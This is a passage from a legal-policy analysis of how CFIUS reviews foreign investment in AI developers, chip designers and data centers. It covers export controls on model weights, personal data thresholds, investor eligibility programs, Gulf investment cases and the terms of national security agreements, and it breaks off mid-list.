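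Export controls overlap with CFIUS's concerns. Suppose a foreign investor sends an engineer to work at an AI developer, and the developer gives the engineer the weights of its best model. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. If Commerce controlled those weights, the developer would need a license even though the files never left the building. If Commerce didn't control them, the developer usually wouldn't need a license, although restrictions on particular countries, users and end uses could still apply.

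Someone who uses a model over the internet, for example by typing a question into Claude, receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. According to Mayer Brown, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the June letter, Commerce instead treated access to the models as a release.

Commerce's best argument for this is probably that a model can be distilled, meaning that someone can collect a large number of its answers and train another model on them. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled person can sometimes do that, and the export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS explicit power over remote access, which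 suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

CFIUS's test is broader than the export test in that it counts unused access to technology. BIS has said that potential access isn't a release, because nothing has yet been revealed. But an investor with a contractual right to inspect a developer's critical technology may fall under CFIUS review before any export has taken place.

### Published weights

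Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Export rules generally don't apply to published technology and software, and the January 2025 rule also left out open-weight models. One reason is free expression, since requiring a license for published information would restrict what people can read and share. A second, practical reason is that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

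A foreign company can download a model's published weights without buying shares in the developer, so reviewing its investment would do nothing to protect those weights. Published information also can't be "nonpublic technical information" under the covered investment test.

An open-weight developer can still be a sensitive business from CFIUS's point of view. It may have an unreleased model, or training methods it has never described. It may also run a chatbot and hold a great deal of personal data.

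### Sensitive personal data

For many AI companies, personal data is the most likely way into the TID category. The Treasury Department's 2020 rule defines sensitive personal data by combining the kind of data with the kind of company that holds it. The data must be identifiable, meaning that someone could use it to distinguish or trace a person's identity, and it must belong to one of ten categories:

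- information that could reveal financial distress;
- consumer credit reports;
- applications for health, life and certain other insurance;
- physical, mental or psychological health;
- private messages between users of a communication service;
- location;
- biometric enrollment data, such as face or voice templates;
- data for producing government identity cards;
- the security clearance status of government personnel;
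- applications for clearances or positions of public trust.

A company qualifies if it has held such data on more than one million people at any point in the previous 12 months. It also qualifies if it has a demonstrated business objective of passing that number and the data is an integrated part of its main products. There is no minimum for a company that tailors its products to national security agencies or their staff. Identifiable genetic test results count for any company and any number of people.

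If a company's chatbot has 20 million American users with accounts, their conversations probably don't fall under the category for private messages. That category covers messages between users of a service whose main purposes include communication with other people, and a conversation with a chatbot involves only one person. The health data category fits much better, because users ask about symptoms, medication, pregnancy and depression. If only 6 percent of the 20 million had done so in the past year, the company would hold health data on 1.2 million people. Questions about debt could count as information about financial distress, and a mobile app may record location.

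A company can't avoid the threshold by deleting conversations shortly before a deal, because the threshold covers the previous 12 months. Removing names helps only if nobody involved in the deal can work out who the people are. Encrypted data isn't identifiable if the company can't decrypt it, but a chatbot company normally has to decrypt a message to answer it.

A startup with only 200,000 users may still meet the definition. If it has promised investors three million users in its business plan, and health conversations are part of the product, it may already have the required objective. By contrast, a developer that sells its model only to other businesses might hold little identifiable data itself, especially if it deletes customers' queries quickly.

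A leading developer that also runs a popular chatbot probably remains a TID US business because of its data, even after the removal of 4E091, so CFIUS can still review a foreign investor's observer seat. But if the company has no critical technologies, the mandatory filing requirement tied to those technologies no longer applies, and access to training methods alone doesn't bring an investment under review.

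### Critical infrastructure and data centers

For non-controlling investments, CFIUS defines "critical infrastructure" much more narrowly than everyday usage, which often includes AI data centers. An appendix to the Treasury Department's rule lists particular kinds of infrastructure and, for each, the functions that make a company a TID US business.

The appendix includes data centers only if they are at the same location as a landing point, landing station or termination station for a submarine cable. A company that owns or operates one of these centers counts as a sensitive business. A data center elsewhere doesn't qualify merely because of its size or what it does, even if it has enough chips to train the world's strongest model.

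The operator might still qualify if its data center has its own power plant, as some AI data centers do. The appendix includes facilities that are part of the bulk-power system, the high-voltage network that carries electricity between regions, so a plant that supplies the grid could be covered, but one that supplies only the data center might not be. The operator could also qualify by holding sensitive personal data for its customers, although data it can't decrypt wouldn't count.

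A developer that rents computing power from such an operator doesn't own or operate the infrastructure, so renting it usually doesn't make the developer a TID business.

### Types of AI company compared

The table uses the definitions in effect since November 19, 2026. Each company is assumed to have no critical technology, data or infrastructure beyond what its description suggests.

| Company | Critical technologies | Personal data | Critical infrastructure |
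|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a leading closed model, selling only to businesses | No | Depends on the customer data it keeps | No |
| Developer of a leading closed model with a popular chatbot | No | Probably yes | No |
| Developer that publishes all its weights and runs no service | No | No | No |
| Companion app with two million users, running on a rented model | No | Probably yes | No |
| Designer of advanced AI chips | Yes | No | No |
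| Contractor building AI for weapons | Yes, if its product is on the Munitions List | Possible below one million people | Depends on its role |
| Data center operator, inland | No | Depends on whether it can read customer data | Usually no |
| Data center operator at a submarine cable landing | No | Depends on whether it can read customer data | Yes |

The companion app may be a TID US business while the developer that rents it the model is not. That makes sense if the concern is that a foreign government will read Americans' private conversations, but much less sense if the concern is access to the most capable models, because the app may never have had a copy of the model's weights.

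### Should export lists decide what is sensitive?

The best argument for using export lists is certainty. Mondaq's *The Bright Line Gets Brighter* describes the definition of critical technology as a "bright line" for deciding which deals need review. A company that ships products abroad already has to know how Commerce classifies them, so its lawyers can often tell whether a deal needs CFIUS review before an investor signs. Certainty matters more here than in most of CFIUS's work because some filings are mandatory, and it would be unfair to penalize a startup for failing to guess that officials considered its software "important".

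The export control lists also keep investment review consistent with export licensing. If a company needs a license to send a design to a foreign firm, the government has a reason to review an investment that gives the same firm a right to see it. When Commerce adds a technology to the lists with a qualifying reason for control, CFIUS's coverage expands without a new Treasury rule.

The lists can be slow to cover new technologies. Congress created the process for emerging and foundational technologies in 2018 to cover those the older lists had missed. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* notes that most of the controls relevant to CFIUS were already in place by then. Model weights didn't get an entry until January 2025, and the government abandoned it in practice four months later. AI models became much more capable over the following year and a half, and the Commerce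 list now has no entry for their weights.

Besides delay, another problem is that CFIUS borrows its definition from export controls, so dropping the control on model weights also narrowed investment review. The January 2025 rule that contained this control failed mainly because of its expected effect on the chip trade. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies over the rule's impact. Whether a foreign fund should be able to learn how an American developer trains its models is a separate question, and a government could sensibly loosen export rules for weights while still watching investors closely.

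The lists also provided little certainty in this case. From May 2025 to November 2026, a careful lawyer had to decide whether a control that Commerce had publicly disavowed still made a CFIUS filing mandatory.

Treasury could instead write its own definition for AI. It already does something similar for American investment abroad. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, has separate categories for technologies that require notification and technologies in which Americans may not invest. A CFIUS definition could use a training threshold like the one in 4E091, and companies would find it about as easy to apply. But it would also become outdated. As developers find ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations, a fixed threshold would miss more of the models that matter, and Treasury would have to keep revising it.

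## How the investor's identity changes the review, with AI cases

Two foreign funds that buy the same stake in the same AI developer, with the same rights, can face different rules. Certain investors from four allied countries are exempt from the covered investment test, and the Treasury is preparing a faster process for some frequent filers. CFIUS also considers the investor's identity when it assesses the threat that a deal poses.

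### Who counts as a foreign person

CFIUS reviews investments by **foreign persons**. Under 31 CFR 800.224, a foreign person is a foreign national, government or entity, or any entity that one of these controls or could control. A company organized under foreign law is usually a foreign entity if it has its main place of business abroad or its shares trade mainly on foreign exchanges, unless it can show that Americans ultimately own most of it.

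A company registered in Delaware is a foreign person if a Chinese parent controls it. Unlike the export rules, the CFIUS rules count permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals. So if an engineer with a green card starts and controls a venture fund, CFIUS may be able to review the fund's investments.

A **foreign government-controlled transaction** is a covered control transaction that could give control of an American business to a foreign government or to someone controlled by or acting for one. Not every purchase by a sovereign fund qualifies. For example, a state-owned fund that gets only a 4 percent stake and an observer seat doesn't gain control.

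CFIUS still considers state ownership when it assesses the threat an investor poses. Its annual report for 2025 lists government control as a factor, along with "significant ties to third parties" who might harm national security, a history of business in sanctioned countries, and repeated investments in a single sensitive sector.

### Excepted investors

The four excepted states are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Coming from one of them isn't enough to make someone an **excepted investor**. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, summarize the main tests for a company or fund:

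- It is incorporated and has its headquarters in an excepted state.
- At least 75 percent of its board members and observers come from excepted states.
- Every owner with 10 percent or more comes from an excepted state.
- Owners from excepted states hold at least 50 percent of it if its shares trade publicly, or 80 percent if they don't.

Americans count toward the board and ownership totals as well.

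Suppose British investors own 88 percent of a private British fund and an Emirati sovereign fund owns the other 12 percent. The British fund passes the 80 percent test but isn't an excepted investor, because the Emirati fund is a large owner from outside the four states. If the Emirati fund reduced its share to 9 percent, the British fund could qualify.

An excepted investor can take an observer seat at an AI developer without making a covered investment, and is exempt from the mandatory filing rules. CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives the investor control of the developer.

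Heifetz, a CFIUS lawyer, and Grotto, a former National Security Council official, consulted dozens of lawyers and found that clients rarely rely on the exception. The tests are complicated, and an investor may have to repeat the analysis for every funding round because its owners and directors change. The exception also does not cover investors from Japan, France, Israel and Germany, the four countries with the most filings involving critical technology companies in 2025.

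Heifetz and Grotto would accept any investor that is incorporated in an excepted state and has a controlling majority of its board and most of its owners from that state. This test would be easier to apply, but without a further limit it would also accept a British fund that is 40 percent owned by a Chinese state company.

### The America First Investment Policy

In his America First Investment Policy memorandum of February 21, 2025, President Trump called for an "expedited 'fast-track' process" for investors from certain allied and partner countries who put money into American businesses with advanced technology (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Investors would have to "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted in HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). The memorandum listed those adversaries as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North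 Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela.

Trump also promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investment. Dechert warns clients that some Chinese-linked deals in strategic sectors may now be commercially impracticable.

The memorandum didn't change section 721 or the definitions of control and covered investment. Some of its aims require legislation, including stronger CFIUS powers over "greenfield" investment, in which a foreign investor starts a new American business rather than buying into an existing one. CFIUS generally can't review such a project unless it involves sensitive real estate. A foreign state could therefore fund a new AI laboratory in San Francisco and staff it with researchers from established developers without a CFIUS review.

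### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program in May 2025 to carry out the fast-track instruction. Under the program, a frequent investor gives CFIUS detailed information about itself once, before it has a deal to file. The Treasury began a pilot that year with a small group of investors, whose names are confidential.

The proposed entry rules appeared in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Among other things, an investor would have to meet these conditions:

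- It has submitted at least three distinct deals to CFIUS in the past three years, and expects to submit another within 12 months. For at least one of the three, CFIUS must have cleared the deal or been unable to reach a conclusion on a declaration.
- It has had no written finding from CFIUS in the past five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of a security agreement.
- It doesn't have its headquarters in an adversary country, and neither does its parent.
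- No adversary government, and nobody on certain US sanctions, export control and military company lists, owns more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director.
- No other company based in an adversary country, and no citizen of one, owns more than 25 percent of it.
- None of its directors or officers is a citizen of an adversary country or mainly located in one.
- As far as it knows, it uses no components, equipment or infrastructure from companies on three of the lists.

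Some of these tests are much stricter than others. A private Chinese company could own 25 percent of a Singaporean fund without disqualifying it, but a single Chinese citizen on the fund's board would disqualify it. A Huawei router in the fund's office would also disqualify it, because Huawei is on one of the lists.

The criteria for the Known Investor Program "are not formally limited to specific countries", according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Gulf sovereign funds could qualify even though they can never be excepted investors, while a British fund making its first US investment could not, because it has no record with CFIUS.

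#### What investors supply and what they gain

A participant would name its limited partners, the members of its funds' advisory committees, and everyone with more than 5 percent of its equity or votes. It would describe its strategy, its usual veto rights, and how often it had used those rights in the past five years. It would also report its investments in adversary countries, its plans there for the next 24 months, and any subsidies from those countries' governments.

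For AI companies, the most useful questions may be about what happens to information after a deal. The Treasury proposes to ask how an investor's board representatives share what they learn about a company with the investor's other teams, and whether the investor has access to the data, intellectual property and computer systems of the companies it owns shares in. CFIUS could then learn whether a fund keeps its American AI holdings separate from its Chinese ones.

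In return, the investor could submit less information with each later filing, according to CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*. CFIUS would already know much of what it needs to assess the threat. It would still have to assess each American business separately, so an investor cleared to buy a software company might have trouble buying into an AI chip designer.

The program would not exempt anyone from review, and the Treasury says participation doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. Dechert warns investors not to assume the program will change the statutory deadlines. In its request for comment, the Treasury was still asking what benefits the program should offer.

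As of September 2, 2026, officials expected to introduce the fast-track program in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). For now, an investor in an AI company has to use the ordinary process unless the investor is in the pilot.

### The case for speed and the worry about hidden ties

CFIUS itself judges most foreign investors harmless. The Treasury reports that over five years CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the covered transactions it reviewed, about 70 percent of them in the first 30 or 45 days. A delay can hurt a startup that needs money soon, and an American investor with a worse offer can usually close faster. Heifetz and Grotto argue that these effects can weaken national security, for example when a robotics startup that might one day contribute to American military power never grows large enough because capital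 is too expensive.

It is less clear that the Known Investor Program would reduce this cost much. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, while it reviews only 300 to 500. They believe the largest expense comes before filing, when parties to thousands of deals pay lawyers to work out whether they need to file. Speeding up filed cases doesn't reduce that expense. CSIS also found concern in the public comments that an investor whose easy cases already clear within 45 days may not gain enough to justify answering such a long questionnaire.

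Critics worry more about investors who hide where their money comes from. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, support the program's aims but argue that it checks only investors who volunteer. Their examples include Canyon Bridge, a Silicon Valley fund that offered $1.3 billion in Chinese government money for the American chip company Lattice in 2016. President Trump blocked the deal in 2017.

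Swift and Soh also describe the Chinese group Fosun's 2015 purchase of Wright USA, which insured American intelligence officials. CFIUS examined the deal only after Fosun had gained access to the insurer's records.

Both cases show how much damage hidden or neglected ownership can do, but they are weak evidence against the Known Investor Program. Canyon Bridge couldn't have joined because it was a new fund with no history of filings, and a Chinese group like Fosun would fail the headquarters test. The cases are better arguments for finding unfiled deals and for requiring American shell companies to disclose their owners, which Swift and Soh also recommend.

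The harder case is an investor whose ownership is transparent. Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund passes every entry test, owns shares in several Chinese AI companies, and wants an observer seat at an American developer. The proposed criteria would not disqualify the fund for its Chinese holdings, however large. The fund would have to disclose them, and CFIUS would have to judge whether technical information might pass from one part of the fund to another.

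Swift and Soh would exclude investors from more countries, including countries that help adversaries get around sanctions or obtain controlled technology. Applying this rule strictly could exclude many of the investors the program is for. For example, they name Singapore as a place where intermediaries handle sanctioned oil, and Singaporean investors submitted 13 declarations and 10 notices in 2025.

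Looking at each investor's own ties seems better, provided CFIUS checks the answers and keeps them current. A fund can take on a Chinese partner six months after completing its questionnaire. The Treasury has asked the public how often participants should update their answers, but had not settled the question as of early 2026. If the program works as proposed, CFIUS might learn more about a Gulf fund's Chinese ties than it would from an ordinary notice. But officials under pressure to move quickly could rely on an old questionnaire instead of checking again.

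### Cerebras and G42

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group partly owned by Microsoft, agreed to buy $335 million of shares in Cerebras, a California designer of AI chips. According to the prospectus Cerebras filed in September 2024 for a stock market listing, the two companies filed a notice with CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would get only non-voting shares. They asked to withdraw the notice because they believed CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. In March 2025 Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

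Cerebras itself disclosed the terms and the clearance, but the government's reasons are not documented. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that American officials were worried about G42's links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. Reuters reported in October 2024 that the CFIUS review was likely to delay the Cerebras listing.

Removing an investor's voting rights makes control less likely, but CFIUS may still be able to review the deal. Advanced AI chips are a critical technology, so non-voting shares with an observer seat or access to technical information would still be a covered investment. G42 also supplied 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024, so Cerebras had a strong reason to listen to G42 even if G42 owned no shares.

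### Rain AI

Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI. Rain was a small California startup that designed AI chips, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early investor. Prosperity7 had led Rain's $25 million funding round in 2022. According to Bloomberg, it sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm.

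The government's role in this case is known only from reporting. There was no presidential order, and public accounts don't specify the size of Prosperity7's stake or whether it had a board seat or access to Rain's designs. The case therefore doesn't establish that CFIUS objects to all Saudi investment in AI chips. If the reporting is right, though, the case shows that CFIUS will undo a fairly small investment in an AI company after closing, even when the investor is from a friendly country.

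### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought about 8 percent of Anthropic before going bankrupt in 2022. In March 2024, as FTX's administrators were selling the shares, CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. CNBC also reported that the shares carried no voting rights.

According to court records, the biggest buyer in the first large sale, worth $884 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. The company bought about $500 million of the shares.

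Anthropic reportedly made this decision itself, although people sometimes cite it as a CFIUS case. A company can refuse an investor for any lawful reason, even if the government has found no threat. It can also accept an investor that others would refuse. The public record doesn't explain why Abu Dhabi was acceptable and Saudi Arabia was not. CFIUS probably couldn't have reviewed a purchase by either if the shares came with no votes, board rights or technical access.

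### Gulf stakes in frontier developers

Gulf state funds have since bought directly into several leading AI developers:

- **OpenAI:** MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company that Mubadala and G42 founded, joined the $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024, according to press reports.
- **xAI:** The company itself named MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority as investors in its $6 billion round of December 2024.
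- **Anthropic:** The company named the Qatar Investment Authority as an investor in its $13 billion round of September 2025, and MGX as one of the leaders of its $30 billion round of February 2026.

These announcements don't give each fund's share or describe its rights, but no fund can have bought more than the whole round. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in October 2024, so all the investors in that round together bought about 4 percent of the company. The two Anthropic rounds came to about 7 and 8 percent. Each fund therefore bought far less than the 25 percent at which the mandatory filing rule for foreign governments starts. Whether CFIUS could review the purchases depends on the funds' rights, which the companies haven't published.

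Wired reported in July 2025 on an internal message from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about seeking investment from the Gulf. Amodei reportedly wanted the investment to be purely financial, but acknowledged that the hope of more money in later rounds could give the investors some soft power. The covered investment test handles this kind of informal influence poorly.

MGX has invested in three competing AI developers. CFIUS considers repeated investments in one sector when it assesses the threat from a deal, but only if it has the power to review that deal. If each stake is passive, CFIUS can't use the pattern to claim jurisdiction.

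### Buying listed shares

Once an AI company lists on a stock exchange, foreign investors can buy its shares without negotiating with it. Such a purchase normally gives the investor votes but no board seat or private technical information, so it isn't a covered investment, even if the shares cost billions of dollars.

A purely passive holding of 10 percent or less isn't a covered control transaction. Heifetz and Grotto report that foreign investors now commonly keep minority stakes below 10 percent for this reason. Staying below 10 percent doesn't exempt an investor from review if it also takes an observer seat at a TID US business.

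American securities law requires anyone who holds more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding, so some large investors become easier to identify once a company goes public. But 5 percent of a trillion-dollar company is $50 billion, so even a very large sovereign fund could build up an important holding without reaching that threshold.

### How CFIUS finds unfiled deals

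A **non-notified transaction** is a deal that the parties haven't submitted to CFIUS. CFIUS looks for these deals in commercial databases and the press, and learns of others from other agencies, members of Congress, public tips, classified reports and the parties themselves. If a deal might be reviewable and raise a security concern, CFIUS asks the parties for information. It may then request a filing. If they refuse to file, a member agency can start a review anyway.

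In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential non-notified transactions. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two more cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it made a formal request.

All three of the smaller figures fell from 2024, when CFIUS investigated 98 deals, opened 76 inquiries and requested 12 filings, according to Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). CFIUS lost six weeks of 2025 to a lapse in government funding and reported considerable staff shortages, so the declines aren't evidence that fewer parties were avoiding review.

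The low number of requests is also hard to interpret. Many of the thousands of deals may have been harmless or outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. CFIUS doesn't publish how many it set aside for those reasons and how many it had no time to examine.

A big investment in a well-known AI developer is easy to find, because the company usually announces it. The announcement rarely mentions an observer seat or a right to technical briefings, so CFIUS has to ask about the terms. CFIUS might not hear of an investment in a small startup at all, or might see only the name of an American fund and not the foreign investor behind it. In 2025, the Treasury set up a group of scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate and review investments. These specialists could help CFIUS recognize when an obscure startup has important technology.

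### Filings by Chinese and Emirati investors

The table gives the four countries with the most notices in 2025. CFIUS's counts of notices by country include refilings. CFIUS also names the countries with the most deals, counting each deal once, but doesn't publish those numbers.

| Investor's country | Notices, 2025 | Notices, 2023–2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Place by distinct deals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
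| China, including Hong Kong | 33 | 92 | 5 | Not in the top three |
| Japan | 23 | 62 | 18 | First |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 61 | 6 | Second |
| Canada | 15 | 43 | 9 | Third |

Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but not for the most deals. CFIUS's wording suggests that its ranking of countries by number of deals covers only deals filed as notices. If so, Canada had at most 15 deals, and China, which ranked no higher, averaged more than two notices per deal. Such frequent refiling is consistent with the harder scrutiny that Chinese buyers face.

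Emirati investors ranked second by number of distinct deals. From 2023 to 2025, 42 of their 61 notices were in the finance, information and services category. Because that category covers insurance and real estate as well as software and scientific research, we can't tell from it how many notices involved AI. In 2025, Chinese and Emirati investors each accounted for eight filings involving critical technology companies, compared with 20 for Japanese investors.

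CFIUS recorded one declaration and no notices from Qatari investors in 2025, the year the Qatar Investment Authority bought into Anthropic. That declaration may have covered the Anthropic stake, or the parties may have filed in 2026. They may also have concluded that the stake was passive and that they had nothing to file.

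## What national security agreements require

Under a national security agreement, the investor and the American company accept duties as a condition of clearance, and federal agencies monitor their compliance. CFIUS cleared 15 of the notices filed in 2025, about 7 percent, after entering into an agreement.

### The legal basis and its main limit

Section 721(l)(3) of the Defense Production Act lets CFIUS negotiate conditions with the parties to a deal it can review, or impose them, and then enforce them. CFIUS has wide freedom in choosing the conditions, but each one must reduce a national security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction".

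Suppose a foreign fund wants an observer seat on the board of an AI developer that keeps its model weights on a poorly protected server. CFIUS can require better protection if the seat would make it easier for someone to reach the weights. It can't use the deal to fix every weakness it notices at the company. For example, the deal doesn't increase the danger from a criminal gang with no connection to the fund.

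Under President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13456 (2008), an agency that wants to impose a condition must first give CFIUS a written statement of the risk and the measures it considers reasonably necessary to address it. CFIUS must approve the measures before the agency proposes them to the parties. Except in extraordinary circumstances, a condition can't require a company to promise to obey a law that already applies to it.

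An AI developer may already need an export license before it shows controlled technology to a foreign investor. CFIUS can impose conditions only where other laws are inadequate, so it would have to explain why the license isn't enough. It could probably do so in many cases, because a license covers the release of particular technology to particular people, while an agreement can also cover who visits the office and what happens if the investor later wants more shares.

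### Effective, verifiable and monitorable

CFIUS may not sign an agreement or impose a condition unless it determines that the measure resolves the security concerns. In deciding this, it must consider whether the measure is reasonably calculated to:

- be effective;
- allow the parties' compliance to be verified in an appropriate way;
- enable effective monitoring and enforcement.

A promise that "the fund will not misuse what it learns" might work if the fund is honest, but nobody could verify that the fund kept it. A rule that the fund's employees may read technical documents only in one room, with a log of everyone who enters, is much easier to check. The rule might still fail, because a visitor can follow it and memorize the documents.

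The test also helps explain which investors get agreements. According to Freshfields' *After the mitigation boom* (2025), CFIUS has generally believed it can't rely on Chinese parties to comply. Most active agreements are therefore with investors from longstanding American partners and allies. A Japanese fund seeking technical access to an AI developer has a realistic chance of getting it under conditions, but a Chinese fund probably doesn't.

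### Negotiating and signing

CFIUS often writes the first draft of a national security agreement. Momentus, an American space company, announced that it had received a draft with CFIUS's proposed requirements for addressing its foreign ownership. Other companies have complained that these drafts can reflect a poor understanding of their technology, so they need time to work out how the terms would affect their business.

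In April 2024, the Treasury Department proposed giving parties three business days to answer each proposal from CFIUS. After companies and lawyers objected, the Treasury made the deadline optional in its final rule that November. The Staff Chairperson, who manages CFIUS cases, may now set a deadline of at least three business days and extend it. If the parties don't give a substantive answer in time, CFIUS can reject their notice, and they have to file again.

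Parties waiting for clearance to close a deal usually want to settle quickly. If the deal has closed, they have less reason to hurry, because the investor already has its shares and perhaps its access.

The Treasury and at least one other member agency normally monitor an agreement, and both the investor and the American business may be parties to it. The private parties to Momentus' *National Security Agreement* (2021) were Momentus and three investors, who signed for themselves and for two companies. Two of the investors were Russian nationals. The Departments of Defense and the Treasury represented the government. The same departments appear in Borqs Technologies' *National Security Agreement* (2023), along with Borqs, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and Holu Hou Energy, an American business.

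An agreement also binds the successors of everyone who signs it. A developer can't escape its duties by merging into a new company.

### Imposed orders and interim measures

CFIUS can impose conditions by order without the parties' consent, before or after a deal closes. The same risk analysis and test apply as for a negotiated agreement, but negotiation lets the parties point out terms that won't work. An order may be better when the parties refuse to answer, or when an investor already has access and is slow to give it up.

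A presidential prohibition differs from mitigation because the President acts when no acceptable terms would let the deal stand. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) therefore warns against treating such an order as a form of mitigation, although CFIUS lists two among its mitigation measures for 2025.

**Interim measures** apply while the government is still deciding. If CFIUS discovers a completed investment in an AI developer, it could order the developer to shut off the investor's access to technical files until the review ends. This can prevent further access, but the investor may still know what it has already read. CFIUS can also suspend a deal that hasn't closed. In 2025, it imposed interim measures in connection with two notices and negotiated them for one more.

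CFIUS can impose conditions even when a deal fails. In 2025 it signed agreements covering two transactions that the parties had abandoned, and attached conditions to its letters approving the withdrawal of five other notices. For instance, a buyer that had studied a developer's technology before abandoning the deal might have to return the developer's documents.

### The main families of terms

CFIUS doesn't publish its agreements, though some companies have disclosed theirs. Its annual report for 2025 describes the kinds of terms it used that year. The risk matrix of July 2026 adds a few examples, such as periodic reviews of source code and cybersecurity plans that need CFIUS's approval. Gibson Dunn's *Risky Business* (2026) advises companies to treat the matrix as a starting point, because CFIUS may propose quite different terms or decide that no terms would be enough.

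#### Protecting technology and data

**Limits on technology transfer** forbid or restrict the sharing of particular intellectual property, trade secrets or technical information. Their scope depends largely on how the agreement defines its terms. According to an article on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis, agreements often deliberately define words such as "access" and "communication" broadly, to avoid gaps in coverage as the company grows. An AI developer and CFIUS would have to settle whether "access" to a model means copying its weights, reading its code, or just typing questions into it.

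**Access restrictions** let only authorized people use certain systems, enter certain facilities or work on certain projects. The company needs a list of those people, someone to decide on additions, and a way to take employees off it when they change jobs. **Network separation** keeps protected files on computers that the rest of the company, or the investor, can't reach, so a stolen office password shouldn't open them. CFIUS found that one company had failed to keep protected information on its separate network, and that another had failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

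Some agreements require certain facilities, equipment and operations to stay in the United States. A related term requires a company to notify the government before it moves stored data and to wait until officials have no objection. Keeping equipment and data in the country makes inspection easier, but it doesn't by itself prevent access from abroad. Someone in another country with the right password can read files on a server in Virginia if the server accepts remote connections.

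#### Putting trusted people in charge

A security officer runs the required controls day to day. A security director sits on the board, though some agreements provide for a board observer instead. If CFIUS wants the investor to be completely passive, a proxy holder or voting trustee can represent the investor in the company's governance.

CFIUS expects these people to act as they reasonably believe serves American national security. They must be available to meet officials without anyone else from the company present, and must report conflicts between their security duties and any other job they hold there. This role is unusual for a director, who normally looks after the interests of the company and its shareholders, but a director who answered only to the board couldn't give the government much assurance about the board's conduct.

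#### Controlling contact with the investor

**Communication limits** restrict what the company and its investor may discuss, or how. **Visit controls** require the company to notify a security officer, an outside monitor or the government, and get approval, before foreign nationals visit its offices. Both direct contact through channels that leave a record, so a monitor can ask, for example, why an investor's engineer spent three days with the training team when the visit was approved for a one-hour business meeting.

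#### Outside checks and later purchases

A **third-party monitor** tracks a company's compliance on behalf of the agencies, while an auditor checks it at particular times. A draft agreement for TikTok included a third-party monitor and government inspection rights, which a Ropes & Gray partner described as somewhat typical (Ropes & Gray, 2023). The parties may hire the monitor themselves, but CFIUS must ensure that the monitor owes them no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put their interests first).

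Finally, an agreement can require the government's approval before the investor gets **more shares or more rights**. The monitoring agencies could then refuse a further purchase even if it brings no new rights, although the covered investment test usually excludes such purchases.

### A draft agreement for a 4 percent stake

In version C of the earlier example, a state-owned fund buys 4 percent of an AI developer for $2 billion and gets access to its confidential training methods. Assume that the fund insists on keeping some access and that the methods are necessary to produce a critical technology, perhaps because Commerce has put the developer's models back on its control list. The eight terms below show how the usual families of terms might apply. The first three bind the fund, the fourth binds both sides, and the rest bind the developer.

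1. *The fund may read only the technical documents on a list that the monitoring agencies have approved. It must read them at the developer's office and may not copy them.* The risk is that the fund learns enough to help another company reproduce the developer's training methods. A monitor would compare the approved list with the reading-room log and with the fund's requests. But a valuable training method may be simple enough to remember, and no log can show what a reader remembers.

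2. *Fund employees who read these documents will not work on the fund's other AI investments for two years.* This is meant to keep the methods from reaching a competitor that the fund also partly owns. A monitor would inspect staff assignments, meeting records and signed declarations. It would be very hard to find out whether two colleagues in the fund's home office had talked over lunch.

3. *The fund will not buy more shares or accept new rights without the agencies' written approval.* Otherwise a 4 percent stake could grow into real influence after the review is over. The share register, the investment contract and any side agreements would provide the evidence. They wouldn't show that the developer's managers had started asking for the fund's opinion because they hoped for another $2 billion.

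4. *The fund and the developer will discuss technology only in scheduled meetings or on a recorded message channel.* This addresses informal requests for information that isn't on the approved list. A monitor could read the messages and compare the meeting notes with executives' calendars and travel records. A call between two private phones would probably escape notice.

5. *The developer will appoint a security officer whom the agencies have approved. The officer may refuse to release technical information to the fund, and may speak to the agencies alone.* Managers who want an investor's money have a reason to be generous with information, so someone else should make the decision. A monitor would read the record of requests and refusals and interview the officer privately. However, the officer still depends on the developer for a salary, and the post may fall vacant. In one case, CFIUS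 found that a company's majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors, which left it without a security director.

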